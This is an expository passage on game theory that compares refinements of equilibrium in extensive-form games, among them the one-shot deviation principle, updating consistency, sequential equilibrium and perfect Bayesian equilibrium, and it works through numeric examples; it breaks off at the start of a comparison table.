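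The principle is older than its use in games. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* credits it to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for dynamic programming, the study of one decision-maker choosing in stages. *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, 1996) proved a version for assessments under a condition called pre-consistency. An earlier version of that paper, *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (1992), describes the principle as "a decentralization result". The description fits because one could assign each of a player's information sets to a separate agent with the same payoffs, and the agents would not need to coordinate.

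### A plan that survives every single change

Graf and colleagues give an example in which the beliefs conflict as sharply as possible. Player 1 makes a hidden choice between two actions. Player 2 then moves twice and learns nothing about that choice in between. At the earlier information set, Player 2 is certain that Player 1 chose one action, but at the later set, Player 2 is certain that Player 1 chose the other. Player 2 plans to go on to the later set and choose f over e there.

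At the later set, f is worth 2 and e is worth 0, so f passes the one-move check. At the earlier set, going on and then choosing f is worth 1, and ending the game is worth no more, so going on also passes. But under the belief at the earlier set, going on and then choosing e would be worth 2, so the assessment is locally sequentially rational but not sequentially rational.

Bayes' rule at reached information sets is enough to exclude this example. Play reaches both of player 2's sets, so the beliefs there must match player 1's strategy and cannot contradict each other. Contradictory beliefs are harder to exclude when play doesn't reach the later set.

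Suppose player 1 can play Out, x or y. Out ends the game and is player 1's best choice whatever player 2 does. After x or y, player 2 chooses between Stop, which gives player 2 a payoff of 5, and Continue, without seeing which move player 1 made. If player 2 continues, chance moves left or right. Right ends the game with a payoff of 0 for player 2. After left, player 2 chooses A or B, still without knowing whether player 1 played x or y.

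| | After x | After y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Player 2's payoff from A | 0 | 30 |
| Player 2's payoff from B | 20 | 0 |

Player 2 has an earlier information set, I, and a later one, I′. In the assessment we will test, player 1 plays Out, and player 2 plans "Stop, then A" and assigns probability 1/2 to each of x and y at both sets.

At I′, A is worth 1/2 × 30 = 15 and B is worth 1/2 × 20 = 10, so the test approves A. At I, Stop is worth 5. Changing only that action gives "Continue, then A", which is worth

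1/2 × 0.9 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5,

so the test approves Stop. Yet "Continue, then B" is worth

1/2 × 0.9 × 20 + 1/2 × 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Player 2 gains 4 by changing both actions but loses by changing either one alone, when we judge each change by the belief at the information set where it happens.

The fault lies in the belief at I′. Left is nine times as likely after x as after y, so it is evidence for x. A player who starts from even odds at I and then sees left should give x a probability of

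0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

With that belief, A is worth 3 at I′ and B is worth 18, so the test rejects A. Once the plan has B at I′, continuing is worth 9 at I, so the test also rejects Stop. The test can still reject the plan when the belief at I′ is wrong. B is better than A whenever the probability of x exceeds 0.6, so a belief of 0.7 would also have led the test to reject the plan.

### Updating consistency and its relatives

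The condition that the example violates is updating consistency. Let I′ be an information set that player i may meet after I. Starting from the belief at I, the probability that play reaches a history h′ in I′ is

P(h′ | I) = Σ μ(h | I) P(h′ | h), over all h in I,

and P(I′ | I) is the sum of these probabilities over the histories in I′. Updating consistency requires

μ(h′ | I′) = P(h′ | I) / P(I′ | I)

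whenever player i has some strategy that, combined with σ₋ᵢ, makes P(I′ | I) positive. In other words, a player's later belief must follow from that player's own earlier belief by Bayes' rule.

The requirement applies even if σᵢ never leads from I to I′, as in the example, where player 2 plans to stop. The ratio doesn't depend on which of player i's strategies one uses to calculate it, because player i's action probabilities cancel, as they do in P(h)/P(I).

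In the earlier Kuhn poker example, suppose player 1 holds the queen and initially considers it equally likely that player 2 holds the jack or the king. After a check and a bet, player 1 must therefore give the king a probability of 3/4, even if player 1 plans never to check. Applying Bayes' rule only at reached information sets would not determine this belief.

Perea (2002), in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*, showed that the local and full tests agree for all possible payoffs at the terminal histories if and only if the assessment satisfies updating consistency. Pre-consistency, which Hendon and colleagues had shown to be sufficient, also makes later beliefs follow from earlier ones, but it is stricter than necessary. The consistency that Kreps and Wilson build into sequential equilibrium is stricter still, so the one-shot deviation principle holds for every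 assessment that meets their condition.

Updating consistency requires a player's successive beliefs to cohere, but it does not restrict the first belief the player holds during play, so that belief can be wrong. In the false-belief version of Selten's horse, player 3 is certain that the history is ⟨D⟩ although play reaches ⟨C, d⟩. No player moves twice in that game or in the original entry game, so no player has an earlier belief to update, and the two tests agree trivially.

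Watson uses a related condition, minimal consistency, for appraisals, the probability distributions over complete strategy profiles. It has two parts:

- a player does not revise their own plan for information sets that they have yet to reach;
- from each of a player's information sets to the next, the player updates beliefs about everyone else's strategies by conditional probability wherever the formula applies.

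Watson counts the start of the game as an information set for each player, so minimal consistency also applies to the players' initial beliefs. If player 1 surprises player 2 by entering the Stop/Continue game, the formula gives 0/0 and player 2 may adopt any belief about x and y. After that, the formula applies again, so even odds at I must become 0.9 at I′. Watson notes that updating consistency is slightly weaker but has the same implications for outcomes.

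Watson also defines sequential rationality by the single-action test, instead of deriving the test as a shortcut. Under minimal consistency, this definition is equivalent to the usual one. Without such a condition, "Stop, then A" would count as sequentially rational under the single-action definition but not under the usual one.

### Working back from the last move

The proof that updating consistency is sufficient starts at the player's last information sets and works backwards. It relies on a formula that links the values at successive sets. Suppose player i takes action a at I and follows σ afterwards. Then

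U^B(σ, μ | I, a) = c(a) + Σ P(I′ | I, a) U^B(σ, μ | I′),

where the sum covers the information sets at which player i might move next, P(I′ | I, a) is the probability of reaching I′ from I after a, and c(a) collects the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, from paths on which player i never moves again.

The formula depends on updating consistency. Seen from I, the value from paths through I′ is the sum of P(h′ | I, a) Uᵢ(σ | h′) over the histories h′ in I′. Updating consistency lets us replace P(h′ | I, a) with P(I′ | I, a) μ(h′ | I′), so the sum is P(I′ | I, a) times the believed utility at I′. If P(I′ | I, a) is zero, the sum is zero whatever the belief at I′.

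In the Stop/Continue game, if player 2 continues at I, she reaches I′ with probability 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5. With the correct belief, B is worth 18 at I′, so the formula gives 0.5 × 18 = 9, which is the value of "Continue, then B" at I. With even odds at I′, the formula would give 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 for "Continue, then A", but its actual value at I is 1.5.

Suppose an assessment is locally sequentially rational and satisfies updating consistency. At an information set after which player i never moves again, the player can change their plan only by changing the action there, so checking each single-action change covers every possible change of plan.

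Next suppose the full test holds at all of player i's sets after I, and let σ′ᵢ be any alternative strategy. By the formula, its value at I is an average, over the actions it might take there, of c(a) plus the values at later sets weighted by their probabilities. Neither c(a) nor the probabilities P(I′ | I, a) depend on what player i does later. Replacing the later part of σ′ᵢ with that of σᵢ does not lower the value at any later set, because σᵢ is already optimal there, so it does not lower the value at I. The resulting strategy differs from σᵢ only at I, so by local sequential rationality it is worth no more than σᵢ at I. Neither, therefore, is σ′ᵢ, and the full test holds at I. Repeating the argument covers all of player i's information sets.

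The same argument gives a bound for approximate solutions. Suppose no single change gains more than ε at any information set, and player i moves at most m times on any path from I onwards. Then no plan gains more than mε at I, because each step backwards adds at most another ε.

Ray proves the result for a single decision-maker by undoing changes. Suppose that no single change to a plan is profitable, but that a plan with several changes beats the original. From the last change onwards, the two plans differ by one action, so undoing that change cannot lower the payoff from there. Ray assumes that rankings of paths at the start carry over to the points where the paths split, so undoing the last change cannot lower the payoff from the start either. Undoing the changes one by one, from the last backwards, leaves only the first, which must still be profitable, contradicting the assumption.

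Ray notes that one can read the points in the tree as information sets and the payoffs as expected payoffs. The assumption about rankings then serves as a condition on beliefs. Player 2's beliefs of even odds at both sets violate this condition, because player 2 prefers A to B at I′ but prefers "Continue, then B" to "Continue, then A" at I.

Both proofs need a last change to start from, and an infinite game may not have one. For example, a player might be able to quit on any day for a payoff of 0 and get 1 only by going on forever. If the player plans to quit at every opportunity, changing the plan on one day, or on any finite number of days, still yields 0, even though never quitting would yield 1. Ray's version covers infinite trees by assuming that changes far enough in the future make little difference, which is true if the player discounts later payoffs. This problem doesn't arise in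 the finite games considered here.

### Why a weaker condition is not enough

A small example shows why the principle needs updating consistency in full. Suppose that player i has a pure plan, that I′ is the next information set player i might reach after I, and that the belief at I′ differs from the one obtained by updating the belief at I with Bayes' rule. Some bet on the history then has different expected values under the two beliefs, so one can choose a bet that is worth exactly 0 under the belief at I′ and a positive amount under the updated belief.

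In the Stop/Continue game, a bet that pays 1 after x and −1 after y is enough. Its expected value is 0 when x and y are equally likely, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when x has probability 0.9.

We can change the payoffs so that player i can accept this bet at I′ by an action the plan doesn't use, and every other outcome gives player i 0. At I′, accepting is worth 0, the same as refusing. Changing the plan at any other single information set also gives 0, since the plan still refuses the bet. The plan therefore passes the local test. But from I, heading for I′ and accepting is worth 0.8 times the probability of reaching I′. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, more than the plan's 0, so the plan fails the full test.

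### Equilibrium definitions and the shorter test

An equilibrium concept that compares whole plans can restrict beliefs less than one that compares single actions. Bonanno's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which combines sequential rationality with a ranking of histories by plausibility, lets a player change actions at the current information set and at later ones. Bonanno notes that if players could change only the current action, the definition would need an extra condition on beliefs. Bonanno calls this condition pre-consistency, though the necessary and sufficient condition is the one Perea named updating consistency.

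The Stop/Continue game shows why the extra condition would be needed. Bonanno applies Bayes' rule among equally plausible histories. Player 2 plans to stop, so every history that includes Continue ranks below the histories at I, and the rule doesn't connect the two groups. Within the lower group, player 2 can treat Continue after y as nine times as likely as Continue after x. Multiplying by the chances of left gives 1 × 0.9 and 9 × 0.1, which are equal, so even odds at I′ satisfy the rule. Only the comparison of whole plans rules out "Stop, then A" as an equilibrium.

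Konicki and colleagues adopt Bonanno's concept, but their definition, in the version published in May 2026, requires Bayes' rule only at information sets that are reached, so when player 1 plays Out, the rule constrains neither of player 2's beliefs. The assessment still fails the definition, because the sequential rationality clause allows deviations to any alternative strategy, and "Continue, then B" yields 9 while Stop yields 5.

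Konicki and colleagues remark that it is sufficient to consider pure deviations "at I". This is correct if it means whole pure plans valued at I, but not if it means single actions at I. The full version of their paper considers single actions. It cites Hendon and colleagues for the claim that single-action changes suffice when beliefs are consistent, but the consistency guaranteed by its definition is the plausibility-based kind, which even odds at both sets satisfy. Its procedure for verifying sequential rationality replaces one action at a time and finds no profitable change to "Stop, then A", which also passes the procedures for Bayes' rule and plausibility.

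The gap can even let through a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 gets the same payoff from every outcome and plays x and y with probability 1/2 each. Play then reaches I, where Bayes' rule requires even odds. It does not reach I′, because player 2 stops, so Bayes' rule does not constrain the belief there. Their equilibrium-finding algorithm spreads belief at unreached sets evenly over the most plausible histories, which would also give 1/2. All three checks accept the assessment, although player 2 gets 5 and could get 9 by switching strategy.

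A verifier can close the gap in two ways. It can compare whole plans at each information set, which requires no extra condition on beliefs but may mean searching a very long list. Or it can keep the single-action test and also check that each belief follows from the same player's previous one. In this game, the belief check would require 0.9 instead of 1/2 at I′, and the single-action test would then reject A.

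## Which beliefs are admissible

Updating consistency does not restrict a player's first belief, so at an unreached information set that belief can conflict with the other players' strategies. Some sequentially rational assessments depend on such a belief.

### A belief that ignores the other player's plan

In the redrawn entry game, player 1 picks a route only after choosing In. Suppose player 1 plans to choose Out, but would take route A after choosing In. Suppose also that player 2 plans to answer entry with r and is certain that, if player 1 has entered, it was by route B.

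Every planned move is a best response. Player 2 believes that player 1 chose B, and so expects 3 from r and 1 from l. At ⟨In⟩, player 1 gets 1 from A and 0 from B, because player 2 will play r. At the root, Out gives 2 and entering gives 1. Play never reaches player 2's information set, so Bayes' rule puts no restriction on the belief there. The assessment is therefore a weak sequential equilibrium.

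Its strategies are not subgame perfect, however. In the subgame that starts at ⟨In⟩ they are (A, r), which gives player 2 a payoff of 1, but switching to l would give player 2 a payoff of 3. Osborne makes this point with a game that has the same structure. The belief contradicts the strategy in this subgame, because player 2 is certain that player 1 chose B even though player 1's strategy is to choose A.

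Requiring Bayes' rule within every subgame, as well as in the whole game, would force p = 1 here. But adding the irrelevant coin toss that only player 1 sees would remove the subgame, and player 2 could again believe in B.

Osborne gives a second example in which subgames don't help. Chance tosses a fair coin, and neither player sees the result. Player 1 can end the game, with payoffs (1, 3), or pass the move to player 2, who chooses L or R.

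| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Tails | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose player 1 plans to end the game, and player 2, if asked to move, would assign heads probability 3/4. Then L is worth 3/4 to player 2 and R is worth 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, so player 2 plans L. Passing would give player 1 nothing, so ending the game is a best response. This is a weak sequential equilibrium, and its strategies are subgame perfect because the only subgame is the whole game.

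The belief is still unreasonable. Player 1 has not seen the coin, so a pass cannot be evidence about it, and heads and tails remain equally likely under any strategy in which player 1 sometimes passes. At even odds, L is worth 1/2 to player 2 and R is worth 1, so player 2 should choose R. Player 1 would then get 2 from passing, and so should pass.

### Kreps-Wilson consistency

Bayes' rule has no gaps when players use every action with positive probability. Call a strategy profile with this property fully mixed. Under a fully mixed profile σⁿ, every history has a positive probability Pⁿ(h), so exactly one belief system follows from it:

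μⁿ(h | I) = Pⁿ(h) / Pⁿ(I).

Kreps and Wilson call an assessment (σ, μ) consistent if some sequence of fully mixed profiles σ¹, σ², … converges to σ and the beliefs μ¹, μ², … that Bayes' rule gives for those profiles converge to μ. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational.

The same sequence must generate every player's beliefs at every information set, so an analyst cannot explain different beliefs by different patterns of slips. Chance keeps its fixed probabilities throughout. The profiles σⁿ do not have to be optimal for anyone, as Osborne points out; they are used only to generate beliefs. At reached information sets, Pⁿ(h)/Pⁿ(I) tends to P(h)/P(I), so consistent beliefs follow Bayes' rule there.

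If player 1 passes by mistake with probability ε in the coin game, heads followed by a pass and tails followed by a pass each have probability ε/2. Player 2's belief that the coin landed heads is therefore 1/2 for every ε and in the limit. Player 2 must choose R, and the only sequential equilibrium has player 1 passing.

### One situation, two trees

In the original entry game, consistency does not restrict p when player 1 plays Out. Choosing A and choosing B are separate slips from Out, and the definition does not limit their relative size, so p can take any value from 0 to 1, as the earlier calculation with αε and βε showed. (Out, r) is therefore a sequential equilibrium with any p up to 1/2, and so are the assessments with p = 1/2 in which player 2 mixes l and r and player 1 stays out.

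In the redrawn game, let player 1 enter by mistake with probability ε and then, having planned A, choose B by mistake with probability δ. The two histories in player 2's information set have probabilities

Pⁿ(⟨In, A⟩) = ε(1 − δ) and Pⁿ(⟨In, B⟩) = εδ,

so the belief in A is

p = ε(1 − δ) / [ε(1 − δ) + εδ] = 1 − δ.

The probability of entry cancels, and p tends to 1 as δ tends to 0. Player 2 must then reply with l, which makes entering worth 4 to player 1, so Out is no longer a best response. Player 1 cannot support Out by planning B after In, because B is always worse than A. In the only sequential equilibrium of this tree, player 1 enters by route A and player 2 plays l.

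The private coin toss does not change this result. Suppose player 1 enters by mistake with probability ε₁ after heads and ε₂ after tails, and then slips from A to B with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂. After entry, the probability of B is

(ε₁δ₁ + ε₂δ₂) / (ε₁ + ε₂),

which cannot exceed the larger of δ₁ and δ₂ and so tends to 0. Sequential equilibrium thus gives the right answer in a tree where subgame perfection has nothing to act on.

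Sequential equilibrium still depends on how one draws the tree. Hillas and Kohlberg give another pair of trees that they regard as strategically identical. One has a sequential equilibrium in which player 1 takes an outside option, and the other does not. Selten's perfect equilibrium is sensitive in the same way. The entry game shows why. In the original tree, an unexpected entrant has made one mistake, which may have been either A or B. In the redrawn tree, the mistake was to enter, and player 2 expects player 1 to choose sensibly from then on.

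Restricting the mistakes themselves can remove the difference in this case. Myerson's proper equilibrium, which Hillas and Kohlberg also describe, requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one strategy is worse than another, players use it at most ε times as often, with ε shrinking to zero. In the original entry game, B is worse than A against any fully mixed reply, so when player 1 enters by mistake, it is almost always through A. Player 2 then plays l, and player 1 enters. Consistency does not limit mistakes in this way because its definition does not involve payoffs.

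### Why sequential equilibria are subgame perfect, and why they exist

If a history h starts a subgame, every history h′ in that subgame has probability

Pⁿ(h′) = Pⁿ(h) × Pⁿ(h′ | h).

The factor Pⁿ(h) cancels from the beliefs at every information set inside the subgame, so the beliefs follow Bayes' rule at every information set that σ reaches with positive probability starting from h, however unlikely the slips that led to h. If an assessment with this property is sequentially rational, its strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame, by the same argument as for the whole game. Every sequential equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect.

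Existence follows from Selten's result for perfect equilibrium. That result gives a profile σ and a sequence of fully mixed profiles converging to σ, where σ's actions are best responses to each profile in the sequence. The Bayesian beliefs along the sequence are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of them converges, and its limit μ is consistent. Believed utility is continuous in strategies and beliefs, so an action that is optimal all along the sequence is also optimal in the limit. This makes σ locally sequentially rational given μ, and full sequential rationality follows because consistent beliefs satisfy updating consistency.

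### The justification that failed

Kreps and Wilson justified requiring a surprised player's belief to be a limit of this kind by claiming that consistent beliefs are structurally consistent. That is, a player at an information set that σ reaches with probability zero gives up the hypothesis that everyone has followed σ, adopts one alternative strategy profile under which play would have reached that set, and applies Bayes' rule to it. If every consistent belief had such an explanation, the limits would be a technical device for describing a sensible way to reason.

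Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that this is wrong. A simple case makes the difficulty clear. Players 1 and 2 each choose Stay or Move without seeing the other's choice, and everyone expects both to stay. If at least one of them moves, player 3 learns that this has happened but not who moved. Player 3's information set contains three histories, and if each of the others slips with probability ε, their probabilities are

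- ε(1 − ε) for player 1 alone moving,
- (1 − ε)ε for player 2 alone moving,
- ε² for both moving.

As ε shrinks, the belief tends to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. No single alternative profile can produce it. A profile that makes both of the first two histories possible must have player 1 move with probability d₁ > 0 and player 2 with probability d₂ > 0. The history in which both move then has probability d₁d₂ > 0, but player 3 assigns it probability 0.

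Kreps and Ramey found a second problem. Even when an alternative profile exists, it may conflict with sequential rationality's assumption that nobody will deviate again. This can happen when another player's information set comes before player 3's on one path and after it on another. To explain the first path, player 3 may have to suppose that the other player deviates from σ at the other player's set. To evaluate the second path, player 3 must predict that the same player will follow σ there.

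Both difficulties disappear if a player may average several alternative profiles. In the example, player 3 can put probability 1/2 on "only player 1 moved" and 1/2 on "only player 2 moved", which gives the required belief. But player 3 then treats the two moves as correlated, believing that player 1 moved if and only if player 2 did not, although they chose separately. Kreps and Ramey observe that anyone who accepts this sort of correlation may find other sorts reasonable too, including some that consistency forbids.

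Hillas and Kohlberg call the original justification for consistency "fatally flawed" but view the condition itself more favourably. They cite Kohlberg and Reny, who derive it from the idea that the players' view of how people play the game is settled, so that seeing what happened in an identical situation would not change it. For such players, one person's slip gives no information about how anyone else will behave. The argument is weaker for players who are still learning how others behave, since a surprise from one player could well change their opinion of the rest.

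### Ranking histories by plausibility

Consistency is also awkward to check, because one must either find a suitable sequence of strategies or prove that none exists. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, replaces the sequence with a ranking. A plausibility order ranks all the histories in a game, with ties allowed, and obeys these rules:

- Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible.
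- At every decision, at least one action leaves plausibility unchanged, and an action that does so at one history does so at every history in the same information set.
- Chance moves always leave plausibility unchanged.

An assessment is AGM-consistent if some plausibility order meets two conditions. The strategies must give positive probability to exactly the actions that preserve plausibility, and the beliefs must give positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories in each information set. AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who developed a theory of how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them.

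In the redrawn entry game, player 1 plans A after In, so ⟨In, A⟩ is as plausible as ⟨In⟩. Player 1 does not plan B, so ⟨In, B⟩ is less plausible than ⟨In⟩ and therefore less plausible than ⟨In, A⟩. Player 2 must then be certain of A. Kreps-Wilson consistency gives the same result, but this argument does not use limits. In the original game, ⟨A⟩ and ⟨B⟩ are both less plausible than the root but can be ranked in any order relative to each other, so every p is possible.

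The condition also restricts beliefs in games without proper subgames. In one of Bonanno's examples, player 1 chooses a, b or c, and c ends the game. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 chooses f or g without knowing whether the history is ⟨a⟩, ⟨b, d⟩ or ⟨b, e⟩. The payoffs are as follows.

| History when player 3 moves | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨a⟩ | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| ⟨b, d⟩ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
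| ⟨b, e⟩ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

If player 1 chooses c, everyone's payoffs are (1, 0, 0). The plans c, d and f form a Nash equilibrium, which is subgame perfect because the game has no proper subgames. Player 3 does better with g after ⟨a⟩ and after ⟨b, d⟩, so f can be a best response only if player 3's belief gives weight to ⟨b, e⟩. But player 2 plans d, so ⟨b, e⟩ is less plausible than ⟨b, d⟩. AGM-consistency rules out such a belief because player 3 would be assuming that two players had deviated when one deviation is enough to explain the situation.

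### Adding probabilities to the ranking

A ranking determines which histories a player considers possible but not how likely they are. If player 1 in the original entry game chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2, the two histories are equally plausible, and AGM-consistency requires only that p lie strictly between 0 and 1. Bonanno therefore adds a condition that applies Bayes' rule separately at each level of plausibility.

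Take a class E of equally plausible histories that includes at least one to which μ gives positive probability. There must be a probability distribution ν over the histories in E that μ considers possible, with two properties. If one of these histories, h′, continues another, h, by the actions a₁, …, aₘ, then

ν(h′) = ν(h) × σ(a₁) × … × σ(aₘ).

And if the most plausible histories in an information set I belong to E, then

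μ(h | I) = ν(h) / ν(I).

At the top level, this condition is Bayes' rule at reached information sets, and at lower levels it governs beliefs after a surprise. Suppose that in the redrawn entry game player 1 plans Out but, after In, would choose A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Then ⟨In⟩, ⟨In, A⟩ and ⟨In, B⟩ are equally plausible, all at least one step below the root, and the condition gives p = 3/4.

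Bonanno's perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment that satisfies this condition and is both AGM-consistent and sequentially rational. Other authors use the name for different concepts. Bonanno proves that his concept lies between subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium.

To prove the first half, let h be the start of a subgame. No history in the subgame is more plausible than h, and the histories that σ reaches from h are as plausible as h. At any information set that σ reaches from h, the histories it reaches are therefore the most plausible ones, and the Bayesian condition gives each its conditional probability from h onwards. Sequential rationality then makes σ a Nash equilibrium of the subgame. The example with c, d and f shows that the converse is false.

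For the second half, Bonanno uses a result of Kreps and Wilson. In a consistent assessment, each action can be given a whole number, 0 if players use it and positive if they don't, so that the beliefs in each information set give positive probability to exactly the histories with the lowest total. These totals measure how large a mistake each history requires, and ranking histories by them produces a plausibility order. Every sequential equilibrium is therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Since every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, it also has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

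Some perfect Bayesian equilibria are not sequential, because a plausibility order can treat the same slip as larger in one place than in another. In Bonanno's example, player 1 plans to end the game but could choose b, c, d or e. Player 2 learns only whether the choice came from {b, c}, in which case the plan is g rather than h, or from {d, e}, in which case it is r rather than s. Player 3 then moves at one of four information sets with these beliefs:

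| Information set | Histories player 3 considers possible |
|---|---|
| {⟨b, g⟩, ⟨d, r⟩} | both |
| {⟨c, g⟩, ⟨e, r⟩} | both |
| {⟨b, h⟩, ⟨d, s⟩} | both |
| {⟨c, h⟩, ⟨e, s⟩} | only ⟨e, s⟩ |

If small mistakes generated these beliefs, the first row would make b and d mistakes of comparable size, and the second would make c and e comparable. The first and third rows together would make h and s comparable. Then ⟨c, h⟩ and ⟨e, s⟩ would be comparable too, but player 3 rules out ⟨c, h⟩. A plausibility order can allow for this by having h reduce plausibility more after c than after b, even though player 2 cannot tell b from c.

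Bonanno (2014) identifies two further requirements for sequential equilibrium. Plausibility must have a numerical representation in which a given action lowers it by the same amount at every history in an information set, and the Bayesian condition must be stronger.

### A deviation as news about something the sender never saw

Bonanno's conditions do not rule out the bad equilibrium of the coin game. Heads and tails are equally plausible, and each becomes less plausible after a pass, but the plausibility order can rank the two resulting histories equally. Neither history continues the other, so the Bayesian condition does not fix their relative probability, and player 2 may assign heads a probability of 3/4.

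Watson shows how much can depend on such beliefs with an example from information design, the study of how to influence people by choosing what they will learn. The state is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Without seeing the state, a sender picks an experiment, a rule giving the probability of each result, 0 or 1, in each state. A receiver sees the experiment and its result but not the state, and then takes action 0 or action 1. Action 0 gives the receiver a payoff of 0, while action 1 gives 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender wants the receiver to take action 1 in either state.

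If the receiver believes in state 1 with probability b, action 1 is worth

b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−2) = 3b − 2,

so the receiver is willing to take it only if b is at least 2/3. Consider experiments that always give result 1 in state 1 and give it with probability x in state 0. After result 1, Bayes' rule gives b = 1/(1 + x), which is at least 2/3 if x is at most 1/2. The sender therefore does best with x = 1/2. Result 1 then occurs with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, the receiver's belief is exactly 2/3, and the receiver, who is indifferent, takes action 1. Revealing the state completely, with x = 0, would produce action 1 only half the time.

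Yet full revelation is part of a weak sequential equilibrium. If the sender switches to x = 1/2 and the result is 1, the receiver becomes certain that the state is 0 and takes action 0. Similar beliefs deter every other profitable switch. The receiver treats the choice of experiment as evidence about the state, even though the sender knew nothing about the state when choosing it.

Sequential equilibrium excludes this belief, but Kreps and Wilson defined it only for finite games, and here the sender can choose from infinitely many experiments. With a finite list of experiments, sequential equilibrium predicts that the sender chooses one close to x = 1/2. Economists usually reach that answer by working out the receiver's response as if the experiment had been imposed from outside, which ignores what a surprised receiver would believe. Watson looked at ten articles with similar features from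 five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One did not define its equilibrium concept formally, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game. Watson puts an earlier paper of his own in the second group.

Redrawing the tree can eliminate the strange equilibrium. If chance picks the result first and the state only after the receiver has acted, the receiver's belief about the state is a forecast of a future move, and σ already fixes it. Some games can't be redrawn this way. One example has two sender-receiver pairs, each concerned with its own state, and each sender sees the other pair's state. If both states were drawn after the receivers acted, the first sender would have to wait for the second receiver, who waits for the second sender, who waits for the first receiver, who waits for the first sender. Watson also thinks it undesirable for a solution concept to give different predictions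 for strategically equivalent games.

### Plain consistency

Watson's remedy applies to appraisals, his term for a player's probability distributions over complete strategy profiles. Suppose a player's appraisal at one information set treats two parts of the strategy profile as independent, and by the next information set the player has learned only that the first part lies in one set and the second part lies in another. Plain consistency then requires the player to update the two parts separately. In particular, if the player had given positive probability to what they learned about the first part, Bayes' rule applies to that part, even if they had given probability zero to what they learned about the second.

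In the information design game, the receiver's initial appraisal treats chance's moves and the sender's choice as independent. If the receiver observes x = 1/2 and result 1, the sender's choice is unexpected but the result is not, since chance would produce it with probability 3/4. The receiver must therefore use Bayes' rule to update the belief about the state, which gives 2/3. If the sender chooses an x slightly below 1/2, the belief is slightly above 2/3 and the receiver strictly prefers action 1, so the sender can get action 1 with a probability as close to 3/4 as desired. Full revelation gets action 1 with probability only 1/2, so it can no longer be an equilibrium. In the coin game, the same reasoning keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 after a pass.

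Watson proves that a moderate version of the condition, which applies only where the player's information divides neatly into two such parts, already implies subgame perfection. Before play reaches a subgame, players learn nothing about how people will behave in it, so they cannot have changed their beliefs about that behaviour. In the redrawn entry game, player 2 learns from entry that player 1 chose In, but not how player 1 would choose between A and B. Player 2 therefore still believes that player 1 would choose A, which eliminates Out.

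However, the two entry games still have different equilibria under plain consistency. In the original tree, Out, A and B are alternatives in a single decision, and player 2 initially assigns probability zero to both A and B. Bayes' rule therefore does not apply, and (Out, r) survives, as it does under sequential equilibrium. Kreps-Wilson consistency implies plain consistency, so plain consistency cannot remove an equilibrium that Kreps-Wilson consistency allows.

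Analysts can also apply the condition to as many parts of a game as they like, and Watson takes no position on how widely they should apply it.

### Should players treat surprises as unrelated?

Plain consistency and Kreps-Wilson consistency both limit how far one player's deviation can change beliefs about other moves. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, question whether a general theory should impose this limit. In their example, three firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Firms A and B decide simultaneously, and C chooses after seeing B's decision but not A's.

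Suppose everyone expects all three to invest, but B does not invest. In a sequential equilibrium, C still believes that A invested, so C expects 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 from investing and invests. But C might suspect that a shock hit both A and B. If C thinks it more likely than not that A also stayed out, investing has a negative expected value, so C should not invest. The model includes no such shock, but a real firm in C's position could reasonably worry about one.

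Merotto and Wolitzky's concept allows this belief. Besides sequential rationality, it requires that all players' beliefs come from one conditional probability system, which gives the probability of any set of outcomes conditional on any other, even one with probability zero. Equivalently, each history has a rank, which measures how strongly players disbelieve that play will reach it, and a probability relative to other histories of the same rank. Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies, including after surprises, but the concept does not restrict their beliefs immediately after a surprise. It implies subgame perfection. The bad equilibrium in the coin game also satisfies it, because a pass may coincide with heads for reasons outside the model.

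Neither this concept nor Watson's is stricter than the other. In another of Merotto and Wolitzky's examples, A unexpectedly deviates in one of two ways, B then randomises evenly, and C sees what B did but not which deviation A chose. B's action gives no information about A's deviation, so a common probability system requires C to hold the same belief about A after either action. Plain consistency allows the two beliefs to differ, because it compares only a player's successive information sets, and neither of C's two sets follows the other.

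In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria and Cross-Pair Independence from Common Actions*, Dilmé (2026) takes the opposite view on independence and tries to make it easier to use. The method compares the relative likelihoods of two pairs of histories after cancelling the actions the pairs have in common. In the coin game, cancelling the pass from both of player 2's histories leaves heads and tails, which are equally likely, so player 2 must assign probability 1/2 to each history. Dilmé shows that extending the cancellations from pairs to arbitrary collections of histories gives exactly Kreps-Wilson consistency, without using sequences of strategies.

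The choice between these conditions therefore depends partly on the application. Independence suits the coin game, where player 1 cannot know what the coin shows. It is less compelling for firms in the same market, whose surprises may have a common cause. The table compares the main concepts, all of which require sequential rationality. All except the first also require Bayes' rule at reached information sets.

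| Concept | What it requires of beliefs at unreached sets | Allows the 3/4 belief in the coin game? | Implies subgame perfection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential rationality alone | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Weak sequential equilibrium | Nothing | Yes | No |
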